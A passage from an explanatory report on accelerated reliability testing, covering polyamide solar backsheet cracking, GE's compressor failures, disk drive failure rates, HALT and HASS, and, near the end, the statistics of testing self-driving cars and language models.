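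A cooler test would produce failures from B, but slowly. The two median lives are equal at about 96 °C, and below that temperature B usually causes failure first. At 85 °C, B's median life is 13,300 hours and A's is 25,900. But it would take about 7,000 hours, or almost ten months, for a tenth of the units to fail, and a 2,000-hour test at 85 °C would probably produce no failures. The engineer would do better to find a variable that speeds up B more than A, such as voltage or humidity, or to measure the damage from B before it destroys a unit.

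If A comes from a weak part, the engineer can also strengthen the part and test again. *Achieving Product Reliability* (Meeker, 2021) describes a test of 66 washing-machine motors that ran almost continuously for six months, each month equivalent to 3.5 years of washing. Seven motors failed because of a plastic part, the first after the equivalent of 4.5 years, and seven failed because of their bearings, the first after 9.6 years. The engineers had not expected the plastic part to fail, but they could easily eliminate the problem. If it had broken in every motor within nine simulated years, they would have seen no bearing failures and might have thought the motor needed only a better plastic part.

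Some causes of failure are absent from the laboratory. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) gives field records for Device-G, a product with a design life of 300,000 cycles that failed in customers' hands faster than its maker had expected. Of the 30 units, 7 had worn out, 15 had failed from electrical surges and 8 were still working. Running such a device faster on a steady laboratory power supply would produce the wear but not the surges, however long the test lasted.

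### The polyamide backsheets

The solar backsheets that cracked were a three-layer type called AAA. The thin inner and outer layers were polyamide, and the thicker core was a blend of polyamide and polypropylene reinforced with glass fibre. Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis*, say that polyamide backsheets became popular because they were cheaper and easier to recycle than the established fluorine-based plastics.

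According to NIST, many of the panels installed between 2010 and 2012 had polyamide backsheets, which cracked in as little as four years although they met the standard requirements. Owen-Bellini and colleagues cite a failure rate of more than 90 per cent within seven years. They put the total installed at more than 12 gigawatts, or about 48 million panels at 250 watts each. The cracks go right through the backsheet, so they can expose people to electric shock and let in moisture that corrodes the cells. Owners often had to replace whole panels, and the backsheet manufacturer's bankruptcy made it harder to recover the cost.

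The panels had passed the tests in IEC 61215, the international standard for certifying solar panels. These tests include damp heat, temperature cycling, ultraviolet light and mechanical load, and laboratories mostly apply them one at a time. Certification is a pass-or-fail check and does not predict how many years a panel will last, but buyers had little other evidence about a new material.

No single stress cracks the film within a test of ordinary length. Ultraviolet light makes the polyamide surface react with oxygen, which leaves it brittle and covered in cracks a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Heat speeds up this reaction and, possibly helped by humidity, also makes the polypropylene in the core crystallise, which probably helps cracks spread. When the panel gets cold, the plastic shrinks against the stiff metal ribbons that connect the cells, and this pulls the small cracks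 open until they run through the whole film. A laboratory therefore misses this failure if it exposes the film to ultraviolet light without cooling it, or if it cools a new film, which is still tough enough to take the strain.

Owen-Bellini and colleagues checked this with two samples that each received mainly one stress. One spent 2,000 hours in the dark at 90 °C. The other spent 1,500 hours under ultraviolet light at 45 °C and received more than four times the ultraviolet dose of the sample that later cracked in their combined test. Both showed little or no degradation. The sample under the lamp was cooler, and the researchers think ultraviolet light does much more damage when the plastic is hot.

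Laws for two accelerating variables, such as Peck's, multiply the effects of two stresses on one process. They would not have helped here, because the backsheet failed through several processes, and each made the next more harmful. An engineer would have had to know the sequence before writing a law for it. *Impact of environmental variables on the degradation of photovoltaic components* reports a similar difficulty with field data from polyamide backsheets in five places with different climates. Individual chemical changes varied with individual conditions, such as the amount of reflected sunlight or the temperature of the panel, but cracking had no simple correlation with any single condition.

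### Reproducing the crack and its cause

To find failures like this, researchers developed combined-accelerated stress testing (C-AST), which applies the stresses of outdoor use together or in quick succession to small working panels. In the chamber that Owen-Bellini and colleagues used, a lamp imitates sunlight and reflectors direct some of the light onto the back of the panel. The panel's temperature ranges from −20 °C to 90 °C and the relative humidity from 28 to 95 per cent. The chamber also sprays water, applies voltage and presses on the glass as wind would. The designers use only stress levels that could occur in nature, so that the test does not create failures that would never happen in service.

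Owen-Bellini and colleagues tested two small panels with AAA backsheets. The first had no large cracks after 84 days. The second was tested for 184 days and cracked over the metal ribbons about three weeks before the end. It also had a different encapsulant (the clear layer around the cells), which let ultraviolet light through, so it is unclear how much the longer test and the encapsulant each contributed to the cracking.

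Cracks in the laboratory and in the field could have different causes, as they probably did in the brittle polyester backsheets from Japan and from damp heat. The researchers therefore made three main comparisons between their samples and backsheets from four panels that had been used outdoors in Italy, China and the United States (in Tonopah, which the paper places in Arizona but which may be the town in Nevada).

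The infrared light a plastic absorbs shows which chemical bonds it contains. By this measure, the outer surface of every outdoor sample had the same new compounds as in C-AST, formed when ultraviolet light makes polyamide react with oxygen. Sunlight first produces imides, which break down into acids if there is enough water. As expected, the backsheet from dry Tonopah had more imides, and those from damper places had more acids.

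They also found that the polypropylene in the core had become more crystalline in C-AST and in every outdoor sample except the one from Tonopah. The increase was largest in the panel that cracked in C-AST, which could mean that the test was too harsh. The researchers think it more likely that cracks over the ribbons need more ageing than the outdoor panels had received.

Finally, they built a computer model of the forces in the panel. The calculated stresses were largest over the ribbons at −20 °C, where the laboratory panel cracked, and pressing on the glass added little. In the model, the plastic softens and the stress falls at 90 °C, which explains why a test that only heats the panel would miss this crack.

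The match was good for the outer surface but incomplete. The two outdoor panels with large cracks, from Rome and Bergamo, had cracked in the gaps between cells, and the cracks in the Rome panel had started on the inner side. The laboratory panel cracked over the ribbons, starting from the outside. Other researchers have found cracks over the ribbons on working panels, so the laboratory crack was not an artefact, but none of the four outdoor panels in this study had failed that way. Owen-Bellini and colleagues suggest examining an outdoor panel that cracked over its ribbons.

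NIST's researchers have a possible explanation for the cracks between cells. They examined backsheets from panels that had worked for three to six years in the United States, China, Thailand and Italy, and found that the most brittle areas were on the inner side. Sunlight breaks down ethylene vinyl acetate, a common encapsulant, and releases acetic acid, which can pass between the cells to the backsheet. The researchers kept strips of polyamide in acetic acid, water or air for five months. The strips in acid developed cracks like those on the outdoor panels and were in much worse condition than the others. A test of the backsheet alone could therefore miss the failure, even with the right combination of light, heat and cold, because the acid comes from the encapsulant.

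*Correlation of Advanced Accelerated Stress Testing with Polyamide-Based Photovoltaic Backsheet Field-Failures* compared several testing methods with outdoor samples and found that C-AST came closest to reproducing the changes seen outdoors. This supports the method, but researchers already knew about the cracking when they ran these tests. Finding a failure in a new material before it appeared outdoors would be stronger evidence.

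C-AST also does not provide an acceleration factor. The laboratory panel cracked after about 160 days and the earliest outdoor cracks appeared after about four years, a ratio of about 9. But the panel from Changshu, China, had no large cracks after four years, and the Rome panel cracked in a different way after five. An engineer can use C-AST to reject a backsheet, but has no basis for multiplying 160 days by 9 to predict the life of another one.

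### A year without failures

A test in which no unit fails can also miss a later failure in service. In the early 1980s General Electric (GE) was losing market share in refrigerators and designed a new rotary compressor, the pump that drives the cooling. According to Magaziner and Patinkin's *Cold Competition* (1989), GE could make the compressor more cheaply than its Japanese rivals could make theirs, but only by working to tolerances that no manufacturer had achieved in mass production.

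According to Meeker, GE designed and tested the compressor and began production between 1983 and 1986. It stopped the accelerated test after one year because no unit had failed. By 1987 more than a million compressors were in customers' homes. The first failed after a year and a half of use, and GE came to expect that virtually all of them would fail prematurely. It replaced every one it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million. GE also released 300,000 pounds of CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer, in a nationwide refrigerator repair programme, according to the Los Angeles Times in *4 Major Firms Agree to Cut or End Release of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*. This was probably the compressor replacement programme.

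Refrigeration engineers later blamed failures of this kind on a sludge of oil and metal particles that blocked the narrow tube carrying the refrigerant. The metal came from crankshafts made of compressed metal powder. The Japanese company Matsushita also had to recall compressors.

The value of a year-long test without failures depends on how much use the test represents. If a refrigerator compressor normally runs half the time, running it continuously for a year gives only two years' worth of running. Higher temperature and pressure may increase that figure, but only if they speed up the mechanism that causes failures in service. Continuous running also leaves out the thousands of cold starts the compressor would go through in a kitchen.

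A large fleet also produces its first failure much sooner than a small sample does. If lives are lognormal with a σ of 0.5, the first failure among 100,000 units of the same age comes at about 11 per cent of the median life, and the first among 100 units at about 29 per cent. So if the first failure in the fleet came after 18 months, a test of 100 units would have about an even chance of reaching the equivalent of almost four years in service without a failure.

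Units that survive a test may still be badly worn. Sludge builds up gradually, so a compressor with a half-blocked tube would count as a survivor. Meeker's later presentation describes a test in which all 40 batteries survived 7,500 charging cycles, their full design life. The analysts could still estimate when the batteries would fail, as others did with the LEDs, by extending the steady rise in each one's electrical resistance. Engineers could have learned something similar by opening the surviving compressors and measuring wear and deposits, even if they could not have calculated an exact life.

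Commercial pressure makes it harder to continue a test that is going well. Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn, who have long worked in industry or consulted for it, note in *Achieving Product Reliability* (2021) that a company pays for reliability work during design, while the savings from avoided failures come years later. A manager who overlooks a weakness may have moved on by the time it appears.

In another case from Meeker's 2016 presentation, the telephone company AT&T introduced a radically new lead-acid battery in 1972, and an accelerated test predicted a life of 70 years. The company installed hundreds of thousands, but problems began in 1978 and it had to replace a large proportion. The test had either missed the mechanism that made the batteries fail or greatly overestimated how long that mechanism would take.

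### Disk drives on the data sheet and in the data centre

Large buyers of disk drives can check manufacturers' reliability figures because they run thousands of drives and record every replacement. In 2007 Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, published an analysis of records for about 100,000 drives at supercomputing centres and internet companies. The manufacturers' data sheets gave a mean time to failure of 1 million to 1.5 million hours.

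A mean time to failure of a million hours expresses a failure rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the rate is constant, about 0.88 per cent of drives fail each year. No maker claims that a drive will last a million hours, which is 114 years. Makers typically estimate the rate by running many drives for weeks or months, often at raised temperature, and converting the result to normal use, as chip makers do with qualification tests.

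Schroeder and Gibson found that operators typically replaced more than 1 per cent of drives a year. Rates of 2 to 4 per cent were common, and one system reached 13 per cent. Operators may replace a drive that the maker later finds to be working, so replacement rates can overstate failure rates. But even if half the replaced drives had been working, the common failure rates would have been 1 to 2 per cent, still above the makers' figure.

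The replacement rate also rose steadily with age from early in a drive's life, although makers usually assumed that wear would not matter for about five years. A short test cannot reveal such an increase, however many new drives the maker runs, just as it cannot reveal wear in chips that starts in their fifth year. The Google study of drive temperatures suggests that converting the result with an Arrhenius factor may add another error.

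Drives have become more reliable, but the gap between quoted and observed failure rates has not closed. Backblaze, an online storage company that publishes its failure records, reported that about 1.6 per cent of its roughly 300,000 drives failed in 2024. Makers of large data-centre drives now commonly quote a mean time between failures of 2.5 million hours, or 0.35 per cent failing a year. The comparison is rough, because Backblaze also runs older and cheaper models with lower ratings and keeps some beyond their warranty, while makers' figures apply only within stated limits on age, temperature and workload. Failure rates at Backblaze also differ widely between models. A buyer deciding how many spare drives to keep would do better to use fleet records for the same model than the data sheet.

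### Idle time, carefully built units and varied climates

The fifth premise, that the tested units and assumed conditions match the real ones, is also doubtful for drives in a data centre, because they differ from those in the maker's test in age, workload and surroundings. Mismatches are common in how long a product sits idle, how it was made and the conditions in which people use it.

A test that speeds up use leaves out most of the ageing that happens while a product sits idle, such as rust in a washing machine. The grease in the washing-machine motors, for example, had six months to harden instead of 21 years. Meeker and colleagues list ignoring this kind of ageing among the pitfalls of accelerated tests.

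Some products age almost entirely while idle. A car's airbag may wait 15 years and then has to work once. Doganaksoy and colleagues describe the Takata airbags, which led the US road safety regulator to recall 28 million vehicles in 2015. Moisture got into the canisters that inflate the airbags and, over the years, made the propellant more explosive, so some canisters burst when the airbags opened. Laboratory tests on new airbags would not reveal this, however many were inflated.

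Test units may also be better made than the ones on sale. Engineers often test prototypes built slowly by skilled staff, because the factory is not yet running. This matters most for a product like GE's compressor, whose extreme tolerances were the hardest part of mass-producing it. Batteries in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 caught fire in 2016 because of a combination of design and manufacturing flaws, and the company recalled 2.5 million phones. A test of well-made prototypes could have found only the design flaw.

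A test sample can miss a rare defect even when its units come from the real production line. If 2 per cent of units have a bad solder joint, a random sample of 30 has a 55 per cent chance of including none. The laboratory would need about 150 units to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the test would still have to make the joint fail. The product can also change after the test. Investigators found that a design change by the tyre maker played a key role in the rollovers of Ford Explorers in the late 1990s, and results from tyres made before such a change are a poor guide to those made after it.

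The conditions of use are usually the hardest to match in a test, because a maker tests for one set of conditions and sells to people who live in many. Older Takata airbags and those in hot, humid regions such as the US Gulf Coast were up to ten times as likely to burst. In 2007 DaimlerChrysler recalled more than 270,000 minivans in parts of the United States where road salt corroded the sensors that trigger the airbags.

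A product's average temperature is a poor substitute for the temperatures it meets in service. Suppose a device with an activation energy of 0.7 eV spends half its time at 20 °C and half at 60 °C. Its average temperature is 40 °C, but it ages about 2.5 times as fast as it would at a constant 40 °C, because the hours at 60 °C add far more damage than the hours at 20 °C prevent. A ten-year life prediction based on the average would be about six years too long.

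A small group of units in harsh conditions can also account for almost all early failures. Suppose 90 per cent of units work in a mild climate, where their median life is 20 years, and 10 per cent work in a hot one, where it is 4 years. With a σ of 0.5, about 28 per cent of the units in the hot climate fail within three years, but fewer than one in 10,000 of the others do. Overall, 2.8 per cent of units fail in that time, although a test for the mild climate had predicted almost none.

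Meeker gives an example from 2,256 aircraft engines. Their bleed systems, which draw compressed air from the engine, began to fail unexpectedly. A single curve fitted to all the engines predicted that about 2 per cent would fail within 2,000 hours. A plot of all the failures changed slope partway, which often means that the data mix different causes or groups. When the analysts separated the results by air base, one base had a very different distribution of lifetimes from the rest, and the 2 per cent figure described neither group well.

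Conditions in service can also be colder than any in the earlier evidence. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after rubber seals in a rocket motor failed. The forecast for the launch was −1 °C, and the coldest of the 24 earlier launches had been at 12 °C. Engineers listed earlier seal failures but left out the flights without any, which hid the relation between cold and failure, much as leaving out the survivors distorts a life test. A later analysis of every flight estimated that the risk of failure at about −1 °C was at least one in eight, although that estimate was itself an extrapolation over 13 degrees. High-temperature tests don't reveal such failures, because rubber seals become more flexible when they are warm.

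A manufacturer that knows how conditions vary in service can include that variation in its prediction. Meeker and Escobar (1999), in *Accelerated Life Tests*, describe methods for predicting field life from laboratory results when customers' rates of use differ and the environment varies by place and time. These methods need records of real conditions and cannot account for unmeasured influences, such as road salt or acid from a neighbouring part.

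Records from the first units in service are the most direct check on both premises, although they come late. Meeker describes an aircraft bearing cage, the part that holds the balls or rollers apart. Its specification allowed up to a tenth of the cages to fail by 8,000 hours. Six of the 1,703 cages in service had already failed, and the oldest cage had run for only 2,220 hours. A Weibull distribution fitted to these records predicts that a tenth will fail by about 3,900 hours. This estimate depends on the distribution's shape, which is hard to determine from six failures. If the shape is 1.5, a tenth fail by about 6,500 hours, and if it is 3, by about 2,600. Both times are well short of the specification, but with so few failures the engineers could not be certain that the cages would miss it. Meeker recommends adding what engineers know from earlier failures of the same kind, which narrows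 the range of plausible shapes and lets them decide on a redesign before many more cages fail.

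## Highly accelerated tests that find weaknesses without predicting life

Engineers learned of a weak bearing cage from six failures in service, but it is better to find such a weakness in a prototype. Manufacturers do this with highly accelerated life testing (HALT), in which they increase the stress on a prototype step by step until it breaks.

The engineer Gregg Hobbs coined the name HALT in 1988, after 18 years of calling the method "design ruggedization". Hobbs (2008), in *HALT and HASS*, contrasts it with compliance testing, in which engineers want the product to pass so that production can begin, and tend to dismiss any failure as caused by overstress. In HALT, engineers want failures, and may apply stresses that never occur in service, provided these expose weak points that matter there.

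Hobbs had little faith in calculated failure rates. He describes a company that followed the US military's prediction handbook, which treats heat as the main cause of failure, and added cooling fans. The fans clogged with lint and shook the equipment, which then failed more often, so the company added more fans. Hobbs advised it to go back to one fan and clean it occasionally, which solved the problem.

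The word "life" in the name has caused confusion. *In electronics reliability, what are 'HALT' and 'HAST'?*, from the British engineering research organisation TWI, defines HALT as any accelerated method for estimating how long a product will last, which is not what Hobbs meant. A draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2023) lists HALT among the qualitative tests and spells it out as "highly accelerated limit tests", which is more accurate because engineers doing HALT measure limits.

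### A typical run

Electronics360, an engineering news site, gives a typical sequence for an electronic product. The last column lists common weaknesses that each stage can expose.

| Stage | Typical levels | Weaknesses it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Cold steps | 0 °C down to −100 °C, 10 °C at a time | Parts that drift out of tolerance or will not start |
| Hot steps | 25 °C up to 150 °C | Overheating parts, softened plastic |
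| Rapid temperature changes | Between the hot and cold extremes, faster than 60 °C a minute | Joints between materials that expand differently |
| Vibration steps | Up to 50 GRMS | Loose connectors, broken leads |
| Temperature and vibration together | The earlier levels combined, sometimes with an electrical load | Faults that need both stresses |

GRMS measures the average strength of a vibration in multiples of the acceleration due to gravity. The table shakes the product along all three axes and twists it about them at the same time. Air hammers drive most such tables, and Hobbs prefers them because their hardest knocks reach about ten times the average level. The usual settings on a traditional shaker cut off anything above three times the average.

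Engineers test cold first because it usually does the least permanent damage, which lets them learn more from each prototype before they destroy it. They hold each temperature until the whole product has reached it, then check that every function works. CALCE, a reliability research centre at the University of Maryland, describes hot steps that start at or just above room temperature and rise by fixed amounts, so that engineers can relate each type of failure to the temperature at which it appeared.

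Each stage can yield two limits. The operating limit is the stress at which the product stops working properly but recovers once the stress falls. The destruct limit is the stress that damages it permanently. Suppose a router specified for 0 °C to 40 °C restarts itself at 90 °C, works again once cooled to 80 °C, and fails permanently at 130 °C. Its upper operating limit is about 90 °C, 50 degrees above the specification, and its upper destruct limit is about 130 °C.

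Testers often stop too early, according to Electronic Design's *Optimize HALT Results with Best Practices*. Many test a product specified for 0 °C to 80 °C only from −10 °C to 90 °C. The article recommends testing from −40 °C to 140 °C, even if the specification ends at 40 °C, and deciding afterwards which failures matter.

Engineers need to test a product's functions during a highly accelerated test as well as after it, because some faults appear only under certain stresses. A cracked solder joint may still conduct while its two faces touch, and lose contact only at a certain temperature and level of vibration. Hobbs describes 13 samples with faults of this kind. Each failed intermittently under a different combination of stresses, so a check at any single setting would have missed nearly all of them. He recommends searching for such faults with gentle vibration that rises and falls while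 the temperature slowly changes.

After finding a failure, the engineers look for its root cause. If a lead broke because a tool had nicked it, they need a different tool, because replacing the lead would not fix the cause. They then change the design or process and repeat the conditions that caused the failure, to check that the change worked. They also check for new problems, because a remedy can create a new weakness, as the extra fans did. When the product passes, they raise the stress again and look for the next weak point. Hobbs adds a final step, recording every weakness and its remedy, because designers otherwise repeat their mistakes in later products.

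### Screening every unit

HALT improves a product's design, but individual units can still have manufacturing flaws such as bad joints. Hobbs's second method, the highly accelerated stress screen (HASS), puts production units through short, intense stress so that the flawed ones fail before the maker ships them. ESPEC, which makes the test chambers, describes HASS in its *Glossary of Reliability Terms* as HALT at reduced levels.

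Customers then receive units that the maker has already partly worn out. Hobbs's reason for thinking this acceptable comes from metal fatigue, where the damage grows in proportion to

number of stress cycles × (stress)^β

with β between 8 and 12 for most metals under many small cycles. A void in a solder joint might double the stress around it. If β is 10, damage builds up 2^10, or about 1,000, times as fast there as in a sound joint. By the time the flawed joint breaks, the sound one has used only 0.1 per cent of its life.

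The result depends heavily on how severe the flaw is, and catching milder flaws uses up more of the life of sound joints. If a flaw raises the stress by only 20 per cent, damage builds up about six times as fast, and a screen long enough to break the flawed joint uses 16 per cent of the life of every sound one.

The screen can also become too harsh without anyone changing it. Suppose it uses 5 per cent of a joint's life, and a new supplier's joints are 20 per cent weaker. The same vibration is then 25 per cent higher relative to their strength, and with β at 10 it uses about 47 per cent of their life. Hobbs reports in *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS* that several companies kept an old screen after their product's margins had shrunk. At two of them, essentially every unit failed within the warranty period.

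His safeguards are to run HALT first so that the product has life to spare, to test sound units to prove that enough life remains after the screen, and to repeat HALT during production. He also warns against choosing the screen's stress level by planting artificial flaws and raising the stress until they fail. If the flaws are in places that carry little stress, the chosen level will be far too high for the rest of the product.

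### Why fix a weakness that appears only under extreme stress

HALT has no acceleration factor, so it needs a different justification from a quantitative test. Hobbs argues from the fatigue law that, because flaws concentrate stress, the flawed spot breaks first under extreme stress and is also likely to break first in service.

A weakness that appears only far above the specification can still matter, because units vary in strength and some owners treat them more roughly than others. Suppose a joint breaks at an average force of 100 newtons, with a standard deviation of 10, and the hardest knock a unit receives in its life averages 60 newtons, also with a standard deviation of 10. About one joint in 430 will meet a knock that breaks it, but an engineer who tests three prototypes will see them break at around 100 newtons, well above the forces typical of service.

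If the engineer strengthens the joint so that it breaks at 120 newtons on average, only about one in 90,000 will fail. The engineer can be sure that the stronger joint will fail less often without calculating a life or knowing how much strengths and knocks vary, but must know that variation to say how much less often. This is why HALT can improve a product's reliability by a large but unknown amount.

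Hobbs's last premise is that changes are cheap during design, and that makers can usually make a product much tougher than it needs to be for little or no extra money. He quotes a 1990s estimate by Hewlett-Packard that when the company ignored a weakness found in its own version of the test, the resulting failures in service usually cost about $10 million before it could introduce a remedy.

The most doubtful premise of HALT is that the weaknesses it finds are the ones that matter in service. Hobbs writes that "usually, anything that shows up in HALT will eventually show up in the field". But high stress can also cause failures that normal use never would, such as a melted clip. Hobbs accepts that makers need not correct everything, but tells them to judge by the type of failure and ignore the stress at which it appeared. That works for a cracked joint but not for the clip, which is harmless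 only because it melts far above any service temperature.

### The reported results

Hobbs's most useful comparison is of a product that went through both HALT and a longer test under normal conditions. HALT took a few weeks and used four units. Twelve other units then ran day and night for 16 weeks, and HALT had already found 97 per cent of the problems that appeared in them. It missed one problem, and Hobbs blames the miss on a technician who had greased a screw every evening without telling him. The comparison was unusually clean because the designers had refused to correct anything until the longer test confirmed it.

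But the figure shows how few problems HALT missed and does not count its false alarms. Hobbs does not report what share of HALT failures also appeared in the 16-week test, which is needed to test the claim that HALT failures show up in service.

In a similar case, a farm equipment maker's product failed a 125-hour test three times, each time about three-quarters of the way through and from a different weakness. After each failure, the engineers corrected the weakness and restarted the test. HALT on an uncorrected unit found all three weaknesses within hours, along with a fourth. With all four corrected, the product passed the 125-hour test twice. These results don't show whether the fourth weakness would ever have caused problems in normal use.

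The evidence is stronger for failures that had already happened in service. Hobbs says that a three-hour demonstration in 1991 reproduced field failures in three pieces of aircraft equipment, which the manufacturer had been unable to do in years of testing. Two faults appeared at temperatures slightly beyond the specification, and the third after ten minutes of vibration at four times the specified level. These faults were plainly not artefacts of high stress. But the manufacturer chose equipment with known faults, so the demonstration does not show how well HALT separates real faults from false ones in a new design.

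Other results are larger and harder to interpret. Hobbs reports that HALT on an electromechanical product in 1983 uncovered 340 design and process problems, and that correcting them raised the mean time between failures about a thousandfold, to 55 years. The original design must therefore have failed about every 20 days, so the gain was large partly because the original was so unreliable. The product still wore out after five years. At one failure per 55 years, about 9 per cent of units would fail before then, which agrees with Hobbs's remark that most never failed until they wore out.

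Storage Technology Corporation, a maker of computer storage, reported in 1993 that HALT and HASS had saved it hundreds of millions of dollars in two and a half years. Thermo King, which makes cooling units for trucks, found that a development programme without HALT took twice as long to reach production as one with it, and cost about twice as much in engineering and field failures. The two programmes may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the product or the skill of the team, so HALT may not explain the whole difference.

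All these figures come through Hobbs, who sold seminars and a textbook on the method. He says few results are published because the leading companies keep quiet to protect their advantage. That may be true, but companies that tried HALT and gained little would also have had no reason to publish. He adds that HALT always works if engineers use it correctly, which no failure could disprove because he could blame it on incorrect use. He also advises companies that want to try the method to start with a product known to have problems, because a mature one should reveal nothing. This is sensible for persuading a manager, but results from such products are a poor measure of how much HALT helps on average.

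People with no commercial interest in HALT have endorsed a more modest claim. The National Research Council's panel describes it as a way to discover failure modes and design weaknesses early. Edward Thomas, in the 2015 report from Sandia National Laboratories, writes that engineers widely regard HALT as helpful for finding and removing root causes. Neither quantifies the improvement.

### Does surviving the test demonstrate a reliability?

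Some engineers also want a reliability estimate, and treat a few units' survival at one extreme stress as proof of reliability in normal use. Doing so assumes that they have identified the dominant failure mechanism, that the chosen stress speeds it up, and that they know how the probability of failure changes with the stress. Thomas criticises this practice in a report, and had good reason to examine it because Sandia had heavily promoted highly accelerated testing.

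The fatigue law that Hobbs uses shows how much depends on the last assumption. Suppose five units each survive one hour of vibration at three times their service stress, and customers will expose them to 20,000 hours of vibration over ten years. An engineer applies the zero-failure calculation that chip makers use, with 90 per cent confidence and a constant failure rate. The two rows below use the lowest and highest values of β that Hobbs gives.

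| β | Service hours equivalent to one test hour | Share of units shown to survive 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,561 | At least 25 per cent |
| 12 | 531,441 | At least 98 per cent |

The test results are identical in both rows, and both values of β are plausible for a metal part. If the engineer assumed that units become more likely to fail as they age, which is more realistic for fatigue, the two figures would be even further apart. If the product's real weakness is a connector that corrodes, vibration does not speed up the corrosion, so the test shows only that the five units can last an hour.

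Raising the stress makes the problem worse. The two values of β give acceleration factors that differ by a factor of 5 at one and a half times the service stress, 81 at three times and 256 at four times. A more extreme test therefore supports a stronger claim, but one that depends more on the assumed β. Testing more units helps only slowly, since it would take 405 survivors to show 98 per cent if β were 8. The engineer would do better to test at several stress levels until units fail and estimate β from the results, which is a quantitative accelerated life test.

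A milder test raises the same difficulty. *Role of Accelerated Testing in Attaining High Reliability* (Loescher, 2011) describes seven circuit cards for a system in a remote location. The cards were to run continuously, so Sandia's engineers could not speed up the test by removing idle time. They kept the cards at 65 °C for 1,184 hours and saw no failures. Assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, they calculated with 90 per cent confidence that a card had at least a 94 per cent chance of lasting a year at 20 °C. With 0.4 eV, the figure would have been 74 per cent. If the first part to fail were one that steady heat does not affect, the test would show only that the cards could run for seven weeks. The engineers planned to replace the electronics periodically, so the cards did not have to last as long as the system.

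High-stress tests can give engineers a better-founded number for strength than for life. Engineers can use them to work out how confident they can be that nearly all units would fail only beyond the harshest conditions the product must withstand. Newcomer (2016), in *Design and Analysis of Margin Testing at Sandia*, calculates how many units engineers must test to show with 95 per cent confidence that 99 per cent of all units meet a requirement. If the weakest unit in that 99 per cent clears the requirement by half a standard deviation, they need to test 110 units for a good chance of showing that 99 per cent meet it. They need 13 if it clears the requirement by two standard deviations, and 4 if it does so by six and a half.

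These numbers partly support Hobbs's preference for very large margins, because a large enough margin shows up in tests of only a few units. But Newcomer warns that the calculation assumes a particular distribution, which engineers cannot verify, and extends it beyond the data. Very robust parts may also survive the highest stress level the laboratory can produce, leaving only censored observations. The result describes units only as they were on the day of the test, and they may be much weaker after ten years of corrosion or fatigue.

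### Official positions and attempts to reconcile the two sides

The National Research Council's panel says that engineers should not use HALT results to assess reliability, because the tests are short and the stresses extreme. It also says that HALT induces failures that are unlikely in normal operation, which seems to contradict Hobbs directly. Yet the panel recommends HALT for finding design weaknesses, which would be pointless if every failure it induced were unlikely in normal operation. The two positions are compatible if the stress is unlikely in service but the weak point it exposes can still fail there, as in the example of the knocks. The panel may also have been thinking of failures that start only above some threshold, which Hobbs tends to play down.

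The panel wants contractors to give the Defense Department their HALT records, including the stresses, failures and design changes, so that the department can plan its own tests. Knowing only that a product had passed HALT would be of little use for this planning.

The US House Armed Services Committee has pushed for wider use of HALT and HASS. ESPEC, which sells the test chambers, quotes the committee in *Defense Industries*, a page addressed to defence contractors. The committee asked the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Defense Department that develops interceptors, to assess the value, feasibility and cost of using the methods more. The agency reported in March 2014, and the committee agreed with the agency's director that the methods could be useful in certain future projects. The committee then asked for a plan to use them "as appropriate". It cautiously endorsed them as a way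 to improve hardware, and neither the committee nor the director is quoted as treating HALT as a measure of reliability.

In trying to explain why these tests cause so much argument, Collins, Freels and colleagues found that engineers use the names of accelerated tests inconsistently, and that finding and removing defects conflicts with estimating reliability. A decade later, Collins, Huzurbazar and Warr (2024), in *Highly accelerated life testing (HALT)*, still called HALT controversial and poorly understood among statisticians. They attribute this to engineers wanting to eliminate failures while statisticians want to estimate quantities such as the mean time between failures.

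They suggest using the two kinds of test in sequence. HALT quickly shows a product's failure modes, and engineers then choose which ones need a life prediction. For example, if HALT on a new circuit board broke a plastic clip and cracked several solder joints, the makers could replace the clip and study the joints in a quantitative test with several sizes of temperature swing, using the Coffin–Manson law. The second test has to use the corrected design so that a broken clip doesn't hide the failure of the joints.

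HALT will not find every failure mode that the second test needs to cover. According to the National Research Council's panel, engineers usually limit HALT to temperature and vibration, because humidity takes too long to have an effect. The acid that attacked the polyamide backsheets and the moisture that altered the propellant in the Takata airbags both took months or years to do so. New backsheets and airbags could have passed days of heat, cold and shaking with wide margins and still failed this way in service.

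## Speeding up the testing of software and AI systems

Software fails when an input triggers a fault that has been in the program from the start, such as a date calculation that goes wrong only on 29 February. The program doesn't wear out with use, so heating the computer might reveal a weak chip but not the faulty calculation. An acceleration factor for software therefore has to come from running more inputs per hour or using more of the kind that triggers a fault.

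### More runs per hour

Running a program more often than its users do is like testing a washing machine with 16 loads a day. A company that pays its staff monthly runs its payroll program 120 times in ten years, and a tester can do that in an hour. Calculating the acceleration factor doesn't require an activation energy. But the test payrolls have to vary as much as real ones do, because repetition doesn't wear out a program as it does a washing machine's bearing, so running the same payroll 120 times tests only that payroll.

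*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong et al., 2021) gives the example of an automated car that drives 200 miles a day instead of 20. If conditions are comparable, its failures appear ten times sooner, but the test still requires the same number of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes less than once per million miles, engineers need about three million miles without a crash. At 200 miles a day, that would take one car 41 years or 100 cars five months.

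The figure of three million miles is based on the assumption that crashes happen independently, as the zero-failure calculation is for chip failures. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 occasions on which cars from four companies left self-driving mode on Californian roads. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's three times as much. After allowing for this extra variation, they could not tell whether Waymo's rate per mile had fallen over two years. When failures come in clusters, a given number of miles gives a less precise estimate of the rate.

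Even without clustering, testing very reliable programs takes a huge number of runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes ten million runs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are too expensive to run that often for every question a tester might ask.

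### Programs that age while they run

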